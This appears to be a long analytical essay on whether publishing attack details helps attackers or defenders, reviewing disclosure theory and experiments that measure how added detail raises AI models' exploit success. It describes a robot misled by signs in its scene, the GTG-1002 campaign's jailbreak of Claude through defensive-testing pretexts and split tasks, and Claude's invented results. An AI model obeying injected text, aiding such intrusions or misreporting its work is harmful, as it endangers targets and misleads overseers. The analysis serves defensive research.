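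Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the designer of the warehouse robot shouldn't build one that is safe only while nobody knows that it obeys signs. If text in the scene can't change the robot's task, a public entry on the attack doesn't hurt the designer. But if the manufacturer has already sold a thousand robots that do obey signs, their owners have to rely on obscurity, and an outsider can't use the principle to decide whether to publish the attack.

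Kerckhoffs did publish weaknesses in the ciphers that French military schools recommended, and his article promised a new way of breaking some of the most common ones. He argued that this didn't make him a bad citizen, because foreign enemies could exploit the situation all too easily. As evidence, he had the case of a staff officer who broke a coded dispatch without the key in a few hours, after it reached the war ministry on a Sunday when the official with the key was away. An army can also fix the weakness by ordering its officers to adopt a better cipher. His decision to publish therefore rested on facts about the attackers and the remedy that can't be derived from Kerckhoffs's principle.

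### Swire's conditions for secrecy

Swire took up the question of how far beyond cryptography the principle extends. The Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises his 2004 article, which starts from two slogans. Programmers say there is no security through obscurity, and soldiers say that loose lips sink ships. Swire's explanation is that disclosure has one effect on attackers and another on defenders, and that the sizes of the two vary independently. This gives four situations:

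| | Disclosure helps defenders little | Disclosure helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Disclosure helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

Disclosure is easy to justify in the open-source case and hard to justify in the military case, and it makes little difference in the public-domain case. The information-sharing case is difficult because disclosure helps both attackers and defenders a lot, so the natural response is to look for a way to tell only the defenders.

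Much of the difference between soldiers and programmers over secrecy comes from how often an attacker can try. An earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), gives the example of a pit covered with leaves. The pit works well against the first trespasser, but once somebody has fallen in, or has jumped clear and told friends, everybody walks round it. But intruders can pass a hidden camera many times without learning where it is. Secrecy therefore lasts longest when attacks are rare, each attack teaches the attacker little, and attackers don't talk to one another. Attackers can probe firewalls, mass-market software and encryption methods repeatedly and with little effort, and they share what they learn.

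Anyone who buys a robot on general sale can spend as long as they like at home testing whether signs mislead it. As with mass-market software, the manufacturer shouldn't expect a general weakness to stay secret. Secrecy is more useful for the layout of a particular warehouse and the hours when nobody supervises the floor, because an intruder may get only one attempt. The owner therefore has good reason to keep both out of any publication.

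Open-source advocates disputed Swire's starting point. In *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity*, Swire (2004) replied to Barry Fitzgerald, who had argued that programmers and soldiers disagree less than their slogans suggest. Free-software advocates want openness about programs distributed to others, but accept that an organisation may keep its private modifications to itself. The military keeps secrets mostly about equipment that only it uses. Swire called the critique thoughtful. The critique leaves his model intact, but supports distinguishing weaknesses in a widely owned product from facts about a single site.

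Swire also pointed out that the open-source case assumes disclosure improves the design of protections and spreads them to other people who need them. Disclosure helps defenders most when a product has many users, when nobody can reach the legitimate users without also reaching attackers, and when no authority can order all those users to protect themselves. Those conditions fit robots and AI agents fairly well, since thousands of unconnected companies install them.

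### Whether defenders need to be told

Bellovin and Bush (2002) warned in *Security Through Obscurity Dangerous* that when people don't discuss a weakness openly, attackers may know about it long before most defenders do. They thought such secrecy had probably delayed the development of cryptographic protection for the internet's domain name system.

Shapiro and Siegel model a government and a terrorist group that are both searching for weak targets, the government to protect them and the group to attack them. General information, such as data on how a network carries its traffic, speeds up both searches. The group wants to keep searching for a better target, but the longer it waits, the more weaknesses the government finds and fixes. If the government searches much faster, the group attacks early and settles for a less valuable target. If the group searches much faster, any release of information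 makes things worse. Between these extremes, releasing information does more good when the government's side is better at using it.

Shapiro and Siegel expect the government's side to have the advantage, because it can draw on universities, companies and independent analysts, while small underground groups have little capacity for research. Their example is a US border system that checked visitors' fingerprints. Two outside researchers used published performance data to show that terrorists could evade it, and worked out a change that would make it effective even against terrorists who knew how it worked. The officials running the system had not considered the problem, so they would not have known to ask for help. This is one reason sharing information only with chosen experts can fail.

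However, the model is based on the assumption that the government fixes the weaknesses it finds. A framework may attract hundreds of researchers who find weaknesses in robots faster than any attacker could, but this achieves little if the robots' owners don't fix those weaknesses.

Shapiro and Siegel favour releasing information about a particular target when attackers probably know it already and release is likely to improve protection a lot, and keeping it secret when attackers probably don't know it and the improvement is likely to be small. The improvement is often largest where a private owner has too little incentive to act. For example, the owner of a chemical plant would pay to repair it after an attack but would probably not pay for all the medical care and clean-up in the neighbourhood. US power companies began to take stockpiling spare transformers seriously only after many articles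 had described how long it would take to replace a destroyed one.

Critics of openness reply that this makes it too easy to justify describing attacks that nobody has tried. *Protecting Sensitive Information* objects to publishing assessments of weak infrastructure and analyses of creative hypothetical attacks, and recommends self-restraint rather than legal limits on speech. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework gives some support to both sides. Under it, warnings are valuable when defenders face many hidden weaknesses and don't know which to worry about, but redundant when a technology has only one obvious misuse, because defenders already know about it.

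The people who decide what to publish may also favour secrecy to avoid blame. Shapiro and Siegel surveyed 186 US homeland security officials. 67% said secrecy had increased since 2000, and 60% thought the changes had either done nothing for public safety or harmed it. But 53% thought a political backlash was very likely if they released information about a weakness that terrorists then attacked. All the respondents came from the alumni network of one training centre, and their opinions can't show what secrecy actually did. A framework's author has a similar incentive, because they may be blamed if an attack follows a published entry, while hardly anyone will trace an attack to an entry they left out.

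### Whether defenders can act

A warning reduces harm only if somebody finds a remedy and enough people adopt it. Shevlane and Dafoe ask how many more people or organisations would work on a solution because of the publication, and whether an effective solution exists. A superficial change may remove the weakness, or the weakness may be fundamental to the system. Defenders may be able to detect an attack, but that might not be enough to stop it or deter the attacker, and some attacks overwhelm any defence.

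In the case of nuclear weapons, knowing how to build a centrifuge for enriching uranium overwhelmingly favours attack, because it doesn't help anybody build a better bunker. Software is close to the other extreme, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and it reaches users over the internet.

Shevlane and Dafoe treat the difficulty of spreading a remedy as a separate factor. A website's owner can fix it for every user at once, but other remedies need thousands of people to act, perhaps by replacing hardware or giving up a useful habit. Even software patches have this problem. Choi, Fershtman and Gandal note in *Network Security Vulnerabilities and Disclosure Policy* that disclosing a flaw along with an update protects only the customers who install the update, but helps hackers reverse-engineer the flaw.

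Publishing a weakness can be controversial when the remedy is expensive. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a weakness in master-key door locks, a system in which one key opens every door in a building. No simple remedy was fully effective short of replacing the system with one that had no master key. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Schneier (2003), in *Internet Shield*, sided with the researcher, arguing that many customers might have decided against master keys if they had known about the weakness, even if nothing more secure was on sale.

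Schneier is right that publishing a weakness can help before a repair exists, but it mainly helps people who have not yet bought the product. A hotel that has already installed hundreds of vulnerable locks must either pay a large bill to replace them or keep them when more burglars know about the weakness. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly note that "let the users decide for themselves" sounds much less empowering when the users have no good option. A framework that warns companies about robots that obey signs could help them buy safer robots next year but still expose the robots already in use to attack. The problem is worse in industrial control systems, where repairs can take years, and in parts of biology, where there may be no remedy.

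Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI misuse to be harder to defend against than software flaws because it often exploits ordinary social life. In one case, criminals used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited the way people recognise one another by voice, which can't be patched. A detector might help, but using it could mean monitoring calls and flagging innocent ones. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. Their analysis was preliminary and deliberately left out the other benefits of open science, so it doesn't show that researchers should withhold all such work.

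Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) came to a similar view about releasing the most capable AI models in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. Some of their reasons apply only to releasing a model's weights, but two also apply to publishing a description of its flaws. Fixes are often complicated and hard to implement, and nobody can ensure that every product built on the model receives them. Attacks that work by giving a model text to read can have both problems. The warehouse robot is an easier case than the imitated executive because the manufacturer can change what the robot is allowed to obey, and some customers will install the change.

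### A worked example with invented numbers

Swire's model ranks its factors only as high or low, which is why Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) called it "semi-mathematical." The simple calculation below uses invented numbers to show how the factors interact.

Publication adds some successful attacks:

*Extra successes = readers who try × share who lacked the knowledge × rise in their chance of success*

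It also prevents some:

*Averted successes = successes without publication × share of targets that act × reduction in success at those targets*

Suppose 100 attackers read an entry and try the attack, and 10 of them would have succeeded without the entry. The entry tells 20% of the attackers something they didn't know and raises their chance of success by 5 percentage points, which adds 100 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 1 success. Half of the targets also act on the entry, and their protections cut success by 60%, which prevents 10 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 3 successes. On balance, publication reduces the number of successful attacks by two.

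If only a tenth of the targets act, the entry still adds one successful attack but averts only 10 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.6, so publishing it does more harm than good. But if 95% of the attackers already had the knowledge, the entry adds only 100 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 successful attacks, so publishing it helps even though few targets act.

| Case | Attackers who lacked the knowledge | Targets that act | Extra successes | Averted successes | Net effect |
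|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of targets act | 20% | 50% | 1 | 3 | 2 fewer |
| Few targets act | 20% | 10% | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 more |
| Few act, but most attackers knew | 5% | 10% | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.35 fewer |

By the same calculation, publication helps against the original attackers only if more than about 17% of targets act, or 1 ÷ (10 × 0.6). When 95% of attackers already know, the threshold falls to about 4%. An author who can't tell whether 10% or 30% of robot owners would act therefore can't tell whether publishing the entry would help against the original attackers. Experiments can estimate the rise in attackers' success, but not how many owners will act.

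The model slightly overstates the harm because it leaves out the fact that some of the newly informed attackers will run into the new protections. It also leaves out time, although attackers may use an entry the day it appears while owners take months to respond. It assumes that 100 people try, but publicity might attract more. Finally, it leaves out displacement. Shapiro and Siegel point out that protecting one site can send attackers to another, which society may value more.

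A count of successful attacks treats them all as equally harmful, so its most serious omission is rare catastrophic harm. Suppose that publication prevents three successful attacks that would each have done one unit of harm, but enables another that has a 1% chance of doing 1,000 units and otherwise does one. The expected harm from the enabled attack is about 11 units, compared with the three units prevented. In this case publication does harm on average, even though it reduces the number of successful attacks by two.

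The possibility of a catastrophe doesn't always favour secrecy. If the averted attacks had the same 1% chance of catastrophe, publication would prevent about 33 units of harm and add 11. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly say that higher stakes amplify the security effects of disclosure, whether good or bad. An author therefore needs to know whether the attacks an entry makes possible are worse than the ones it prevents. The 1% is much harder to estimate than anything else in the calculation, since there may be no past cases to count. Doubling it would nearly double the expected harm.

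## How much added detail raises attack success in experiments

The worked example assumed that an entry raised newly informed attackers' chance of success by 5 percentage points. Experiments can replace that assumption with a measurement. A researcher gives an AI model the same task with increasing amounts of detail and measures how often it succeeds at each level. This is easier with models than with people, because someone who has read the full account of an attack can't forget it and try again with only the summary.

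Almost all of this work concerns known flaws in ordinary software. In most of the experiments, the model has to produce a proof of concept, an input or short program that triggers the flaw and so shows it is real. A proof of concept is less than a full attack, but an attacker usually needs one first.

### From a description to the source code

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Study on Generating Web Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts Using Large Language Models*, tested two models on 100 known flaws in web applications. They spent more than 600 hours rebuilding the vulnerable versions to confirm that each flaw worked, so that they could attribute any failure to the model. They then gave the models information in the order it usually becomes public. A short description comes first, followed by the patch, the code change that repairs the flaw and reveals roughly what was wrong.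 For open-source software, anyone can also read the complete files that the patch altered.

| What the model received | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Description | 8% | 8% |
| Description and patch | 13% | 20% |
| Description, patch and source files | 21% | 34% |

The success rate rose by 13 percentage points for GPT-4o and 26 for DeepSeek-R1 from the first row to the last. How much each step helped depended on the type of flaw. For flaws that let an attacker run code in another visitor's browser, the patch raised DeepSeek-R1's success rate from 9.7% to 29.0%. For flaws in which a site accepts dangerous uploaded files, the patch didn't change either model's success rate, but there were only 12 of these flaws, and one more success would have doubled the rate.

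Zhao and colleagues then added the surrounding code that the models had been missing, selected function by function, and success rose to 38% for GPT-4o and 54% for DeepSeek-R1. Finally, they gave the models worked examples, made them reason in steps and told them why earlier attempts had failed, which raised success to 68% and 72%. GPT-4o gained 30 points from this guidance, more than twice what it had gained from the patch and the source files together. An attacker who knows how to direct a model can get much more out of the same published text than one who doesn't.

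Every model in that study had at least a description, so the results can't show how much the description itself helped. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) included a condition without one. It tests models on 1,507 past flaws from 188 software projects. GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the flaws when it had only the program's source code, and about 9.4% when it also had a description. The descriptions typically gave the flaw's approximate location, type and cause, and half of them were no longer than 24 words. Two further levels added first a record of where the program crashed, then the patch and the repaired code. Both raised success well above the rate with the description alone.

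Two dozen words of description nearly tripled the success rate. An attacker would probably gain less, because the experiment counted only the flaw that the researchers had in mind. Without a description, the model could look for any flaw but got no credit for finding a different one, which a real attacker would often be happy with. The gain was also smaller among the 142 flaws that became public after GPT-4.1's training data ended. The model reproduced five of these without a description and eight with one, a difference too small to support much of a conclusion.

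### Removing only the words

A framework would never print a patch or a crash record. An experiment on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers and many phones, comes closer to isolating the effect of prose. Programmers attach a short message to each patch to explain it. In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the same code changes for 100 exploitable kernel flaws, first with these messages and then without them.

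The stronger of their two models, a version of GPT-5.1, succeeded on 56% of the flaws with the messages and 39% without them. The weaker model's success rate fell from 47% to 36% without them. Some of this could be chance, since the stronger model scored 52% when the researchers repeated the original run. But it solved far more flaws only with the message (23) than only without it (6).

The effect of removing a message depended on its content. Thirteen messages contained no mention of a flaw that anyone could trigger, and removing them did not lower either model's score. Another 79 mentioned the flaw, perhaps with some context, but didn't explain how to trigger it. Removing those lowered the stronger model's score by 19 points and the weaker one's by about 13. Only eight messages included the triggering steps, and removing them lowered both scores by 25 points, or two flaws each. Most of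 the total loss came from the messages without instructions because there were so many more of them. An author who deletes the steps from a description but keeps the explanation may therefore reduce its value to an attacker by less than the edited text suggests.

Pu and colleagues also took away the agents' debugger, a tool for inspecting a program as it runs, which human researchers regard as essential. The stronger model's score fell by one point, and the weaker model's did not fall. The agents mostly used the debugger to confirm conclusions they had already reached. When they had misunderstood the cause of the flaw, the debugger seldom corrected the mistake, but a sentence of explanation could.

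A true but incomplete explanation could also mislead the agents. In one case, the patch and its message both pointed to one part of the program, but the damage occurred in a related part that neither mentioned. The agents focused on the wrong part in every version of the experiment and never triggered the flaw.

### Where a flaw is and what type it is

A description combines several kinds of fact, and *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) separates some of them. One half of the test has 110 flaws in 15 real web applications. The model first gets only the application's address, then the pages that contain flaws, and then the type of each flaw as well. The other half has eight simulated company networks. The model first gets only a way in, then a map of the network, and then a list of specific weaknesses on particular machines.

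The table gives the average success rate over three attempts for each of the six systems tested.

| Model | Web: no hint | Web: location | Web: location and type | Network: no hint | Network: map | Network: map and named flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 32.1% | 33.0% | 31.7% | 32.5% | 46.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.5% | 20.6% | 23.9% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 30.1% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 12.4% | 21.5% | 20.0% | 13.0% | 13.0% | 17.9% |
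| GLM-5.1 | 8.2% | 14.8% | 14.8% | 11.4% | 10.6% | 14.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.2% | 14.5% | 20.6% | 12.2% | 10.6% | 16.2% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 3.0% | 12.1% | 10.0% | 5.7% | 6.5% | 13.0% |

On the web tasks, telling the models where the flaws were helped much more than then telling them the type of flaw. Location doubled GPT-5.5's success rate, and type added less than one point. Across the six models, location added an average of 8.9 points and type added 1.1. Two models did slightly worse when also given the type. This is probably chance, since the same model often found different flaws on different attempts.

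Inside the networks, the map did not help on average, while naming the flaws added 9.1 points. Only 43 of the 156 machines were on a route that an attacker could follow, and the rest were decoys or supporting services. A map of all of them leaves the attacker with nearly as much searching to do as before. A list of flawed pages or machines removes most of that searching, which would explain why location helped so much on the web tasks. GPT-5.5's failures on those tasks fit this explanation. It found 35% of the flaws two steps into an application and 11% of those six steps in. Once it had reached the right page, it could often work out the type of flaw by experiment.

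AgentCyberRange never gave a model the type without the location, so it can't show that the type alone is useless. A model that knew only the type could at least have tested every page for it.

An author can safely state where a weakness lies in a class of system and leave the mechanism vague, but these results are a reason to be wary of doing so for a named product whose owners have not fixed the weakness. A framework entry that places the weakness between what a robot may read and what it may obey locates it only in a general design. The web hints located the weakness in one product, which was the information the models lacked.

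### Rebuilding malware from a published analysis

Security companies publish a lot about particular attacks, and in 2025 Flores, Huq and colleagues at Trend Micro tested what a model could do with this material. In *Do Security Blogs Enable Vibe-Coded Cybercrime?*, they gave Claude Opus 4, working through a coding tool, their company's analysis of an espionage group's software and asked it to write programs that behaved the same way. The model produced code for several parts of the group's toolkit, first in one programming language and then in another.

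The generated code resembled the original malware as far as the published analysis had described it. Malware analyses cover what a program does and how to recognise it, but they leave out much that a working copy would need. This helps explain why the researchers still needed their expertise to understand the imperfect code and finish it.

Accounts differ on how much work the code needed. Flores and colleagues call technical expertise essential for making functional malware. Robert McArdle, who directs forward threat research at Trend Micro and took part in the work, told ITPro in *Hackers are using AI to dissect threat intelligence reports* that the code needed only "a little bit of tweaking". Both may be right, because the people judging the code were professionals, and a correction that is small for a professional malware analyst can be impossible for a beginner.

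McArdle also said that a model can rebuild more of the malware as the published detail gets closer to the original code. He suggested that companies publish the facts defenders need but leave out complete accounts of the attackers' implementation. This is plausible and agrees with the experiments on software flaws, but Trend Micro's test doesn't measure it. The researchers reported no success rate and didn't ask the model to write similar malware without the analysis, so some of its output may not have depended on the text. Their conclusion that the benefits of publishing significantly outweigh the risks is therefore also a professional judgement.

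### What newer models manage without the detail

Most of these results come from models that are now far behind the best. By November 2026, GLM-5.3, a newer Chinese model, had done much better with the same information. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, examined a run in which it attempted all 1,507 CyberGym flaws with the description and the source code. It passed 85.3% of the tasks, compared with about 9.4% for GPT-4.1.

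Ding and Wu also found that the test sometimes gave credit for triggering the wrong flaw, and a stricter check lowered the score to 78.8%. In 22.4% of the tasks, the description, the patch or the software versions didn't match the intended flaw. Some descriptions sent the models to the wrong place, so the measured benefit of a description is only approximate. But a correction of this size couldn't explain the difference between the two models. Since GLM-5.3 always had a description, we can't tell from this run how many of the flaws it would have found without one.

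*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that models can do without an author's details. It starts where the other tests end, giving the model an input that already triggers a flaw and requiring it to turn that input into an attack that runs unauthorised code. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 210 of 898 tasks, but in 90 of those it used a different flaw from the one in its instructions. Usually it had found a more useful flaw close to the first. In a few cases, a model abandoned the flaw it had been given as unworkable and searched for another.

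The information still gave those models a starting point. Even with a working trigger, which is far more than any framework would provide, the best model in ExploitGym turned only 157 of the 898 described flaws into attacks within two hours. When the researchers repeated the successful attacks with standard software protections switched on, that model's total fell to 45 and GPT-5.5's fell from 120 to 21. OpenAI's ordinary safety filters, which the researchers had permission to disable, blocked all of GPT-5.5's attempts when active. These experiments therefore mostly measure what a model can do for someone who has got past such filters.

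The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, also tested models on a target with no known flaw to describe to them. The target was Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, which had been through a security design review and had no planted way in. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that it tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated fault stopped its last run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

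Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. It also notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model extra access at the start. Extra access helps an attacker, as a hint does, so the result can't establish how often GPT-6.2 Astra would have succeeded without it. But the model did find its own route through a hardened network, without anyone telling it which weaknesses to use.

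The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved any challenges in the hardest category, which Irregular calls elite.

### Whether better models make hints more or less valuable

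Withholding detail can still matter despite the results in Zero Energy, because a sentence is more useful to an attacker when a model can complete an attack from it than it was when that took a month of expert work.

As long as the models still fail at most of the tasks, the experiments that compare them on the same hints mostly support this second view, with stronger models gaining more than weaker ones. DeepSeek-R1 gained twice as many points as GPT-4o from the patch and source files. The stronger kernel agent gained 17 points from the explanatory messages and the weaker one 11. On the web tasks, GPT-5.5 gained 16 points from learning where the flaws were, while the other five models gained between 6 and 9. Inside the networks, GPT-5.5 gained 14 points and Claude Opus 4.7 almost 20 when the flaws were named, while none of the other models gained more than 7.

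A weaker model can gain more in relative terms. On the web tasks, Kimi 2.6's success rate quadrupled, from 3% to 12%, while GPT-5.5's doubled. But the number of extra successful attacks depends on the gain in percentage points, which was usually larger for the stronger models.

The benefit of a hint can't keep growing, because a model that already succeeds 85% of the time can gain at most 15 points. So as models improve at a given kind of attack, a hint should first become more valuable and later less so. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a similar pattern, in which attackers in the middle range of ability gain most from a publication. When attackers use AI models, that ability is the person's and the model's combined.

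Both conclusions can therefore be correct for different targets. For common types of flaw in software that anyone can download, the best models are probably approaching the point where a description adds little. Irregular's harder challenges suggest that a hint could still help a great deal with other targets. The same is likely true of systems that a model can't practise on. In nearly all of these tests the model could try an attack, see it fail and try again, which is how it made up for missing information. Someone without a copy of the warehouse robot would have to rely much more on what others had written about it.

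An author may be right that today's models can't turn a hint into an attack, but the page will still be there when next year's models can. If those models could manage without the hint, publishing it will make little difference by then. The harm would come earlier, while models can use the hint but still need it. At the recent rate of improvement that period could be short, though an owner who needs years to repair a machine may be exposed throughout.

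### Published text as training data

In the experiments described so far, the model read the text during the attack. A model may also have learned the details of a flaw during training, if they were public before its training data ended. It might then do better at exploiting that flaw even when nobody describes it.

Researchers have tested for this effect by comparing models' success rates on flaws that became public before and after the cutoff. In Pu and colleagues' experiment, the stronger model succeeded on 58.6% of the older flaws and 52.4% of the newer ones, and the weaker model on 48.3% and 45.2%. Neither difference was statistically significant. CyberGym made the same comparison for four models and found no significant difference for any. GPT-4.1 had the largest gap, succeeding on 9.7% of older flaws and 5.6% of newer ones.

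In a more recent and very different result, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a test of exploiting known flaws but 39.0% on a version rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The model may have learned from published accounts of the older flaws. But OpenAI used the rebuilt version because the original had become too easy to show differences between models, so the new flaws may also be harder to exploit. We can't tell from the scores alone how much each explanation contributes.

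Such comparisons also miss most of what a framework might teach, which is general methods of attack. A model learns these from the books, articles and code in its training data, and applies them to both old and new flaws. Measuring their value requires training a model without that material.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The models lacked the dangerous knowledge and resisted a good deal of later training intended to restore it, but they could still use the information when somebody supplied it with the question, as a search tool would. Filtering can keep a published text out of a model's memory, but it doesn't stop an agent from finding the same text on the web during a task. Filtering might also be less effective against cyberattacks, because a model that is good at programming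 could work out some of what the removed text would have taught it. For someone writing a framework, access through the web probably matters more than training, since one document is a tiny part of what a model learns from.

### The gap between a flaw and a taxonomy

In all the experiments on added detail, researchers gave the models facts about particular targets. The descriptions, patches and page locations belong at the level of exploit databases, which MITRE placed below ATT&CK, and Trend Micro's analysis is a detailed account of one group's software. None of the researchers gave a model a threat taxonomy and measured whether it attacked better. The gains of 5, 10 or 20 points are therefore not estimates of what an OWASP or ATLAS entry would add, and they are probably too high for most entries.

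The type label in AgentCyberRange is the closest thing to a taxonomy in these tests, and it added about one point on average. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who publishes categories, but the models already knew these types, which security textbooks have covered for many years. A category can only inform a reader who hasn't met it before, so the result is weak evidence about an entry like ATLAS's on invented software packages, where the idea itself was the hard part.

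The researchers also chose the target and the goal in every case. A taxonomy might help an attacker earlier, by suggesting kinds of attacks or target systems they hadn't considered. A test that begins with "break into this application" can't detect that effect.

A direct experiment would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could give several groups of agents the same robot or software agent to attack and a deliberately broad aim. One group would receive no framework entry, and each of the others would receive the same entry at a different level of detail, ranging from the named harm to the conditions under which the attack technique works. The technique would have to be newer than the models' training data. The researchers could then give the same entries to agents defending the system and compare how much each level of detail helped attackers and defenders.

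## What defenders lose when detail is removed

Defenders use a framework entry for several tasks: to recognise an attack, choose a countermeasure, test whether it works, decide which threats to deal with first, and check whether the author's claim is true. Removing a detail can make one of these tasks impossible without affecting the others. An experiment that gave the same entry to attackers and defenders could therefore measure the attackers by whether they broke in, but it would have to measure the defenders on each task separately.

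### What each task needs

A defender can usually choose a countermeasure knowing only the technique and the boundary it crosses, as with the warehouse robot and its signs. This is often enough because one countermeasure can block many attacks. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for version 20 of ATT&CK list 44 mitigations for 706 techniques and sub-techniques used against company networks.

Recognising an attack takes more detail, since the same technique leaves different traces on different systems. A defender who has only a technique's name knows what behaviour to look for, but not which record on which machine would show it. Version 20 has 1,770 analytics for those 706 entries, each a detection rule written for a particular platform. MITRE introduced analytics a year earlier, along with broader "detection strategies", according to SecurityWeek's *MITRE Unveils ATT&CK v18 With Updates to Detections,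 Mobile, ICS* (2025).

A detection rule can carry the right ATT&CK label and still work badly. *Blog Posts*, from the MITRE-run Center for Threat-Informed Defense, summarises two of the centre's studies of this problem. In one, on 144 Windows detection rules, the labels alone didn't show how deep or how good the detection was. The other, based on the behaviour of the hacking group Volt Typhoon, found that rules could match a high share of the group's techniques and still leave gaps.

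Testing a countermeasure requires the most detail, because somebody has to carry out the attack or a harmless imitation of it. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) has developed test scenarios in which hostile instructions reach an organisation's chatbot, with code that lets the tester switch between models. The centre plans to release this procedure-level material publicly, presumably because it expects testers to gain more from it than attackers will.

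Evidence about an attack matters more for setting priorities and checking claims than details of how the attack works. A defender deciding what to deal with first wants to know how often an attack happens and how much damage it does. A reader checking a claim wants to know how many times the author tried the attack, on what systems, and how often it failed.

| Task | What the description must contain | Example for the warehouse robot |
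|---|---|---|
| Choosing a countermeasure | Technique and the boundary it crosses | Text in the scene can change the robot's task |
| Recognising an attack | Traces on a particular platform, or indicators of compromise | The log shows a new route just after the camera read a sign |
| Testing a countermeasure | A procedure, or enough about the product for a tester to write one | Signs to try, and where to put them |
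| Setting priorities | Harm, with its frequency and severity | How many warehouses have had incidents, and the damage |
| Checking the claim | Method and results, including failures | Number of trials, robots used and failed attempts |

### An espionage report without indicators

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, discovered that a group was using its coding tool, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored it. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a few successful intrusions. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

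Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) explains that the group got Claude to cooperate by claiming to work for security firms doing defensive testing and by splitting the operation into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and giving approval. Claude also exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, including login details that didn't work, so the operators had to check its claims.

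Anthropic's 13-page report follows the campaign through six phases. It identifies the attackers' tools only by type, such as network scanners and password crackers, and includes no indicators of compromise. Anthropic said it published the case to help industry, government and researchers strengthen their defences.

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, thought the report failed to do that. "In terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report," he wrote, quoted in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He objected to the missing indicators, and added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that detections for them already existed. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but asked which tasks AI had really accelerated, how often people had to intervene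 and how reliable the model's output was. She wrote that without specifics such as prompts, code samples and failures, defenders would find it harder to learn from the case and anticipate the next one.

The Stack, a technology news site, reported similar complaints from other specialists. One, who writes as djnn, listed what a threat report normally contains, including web domains, file fingerprints, the attackers' tools, a mapping to ATT&CK and recommendations. The Stack also noted that the security company Volexity had published techniques and indicators a month earlier, in a report on suspected Chinese hackers who used language models.

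Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had given indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements. "It's just not something that we wanted to share with the general public," he told CyberScoop.

That answers Beaumont's complaint only for the organisations with an agreement. Others couldn't search their own records for GTG-1002 and had to rely on Anthropic to notice an intrusion and tell them. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, so it might not have known about every victim. Withholding the indicators did little to stop other attackers from copying the campaign, since nobody can learn how to run one from a network address. It may have kept GTG-1002 from learning which of its servers the investigators had found, though Klein didn't give that as the reason.

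The loss is smaller if, as Beaumont also argues, existing detections catch the tools. A competent security team could then have spotted the intruders without Anthropic's indicators, provided the team's detections work as well as their labels suggest.

Some of the details Easterly wanted would have helped attackers much more than others. Klein told CyberScoop that the hardest part of the operation was building the software that directed Claude, and that people had to do it. Publishing code from that software could have given other attackers the hardest part and brought the report close to a playbook. The number of times people had to intervene would have helped attackers very little, and it would have helped readers check the 80 to 90% figure. Anthropic based that figure on request volumes and patterns of activity but didn't show the calculation. Klein gave some facts of this sort in the interview,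 such as his estimate that the work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten, and Anthropic could have included them in the report at little risk.

Even without indicators, the report was detailed enough for some uses. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in ATT&CK, matches the group's behaviour to 26 techniques and sub-techniques and cites Anthropic's report for each. Defenders can look up known detections and countermeasures for all of them.

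### What the analysis of 832 accounts added

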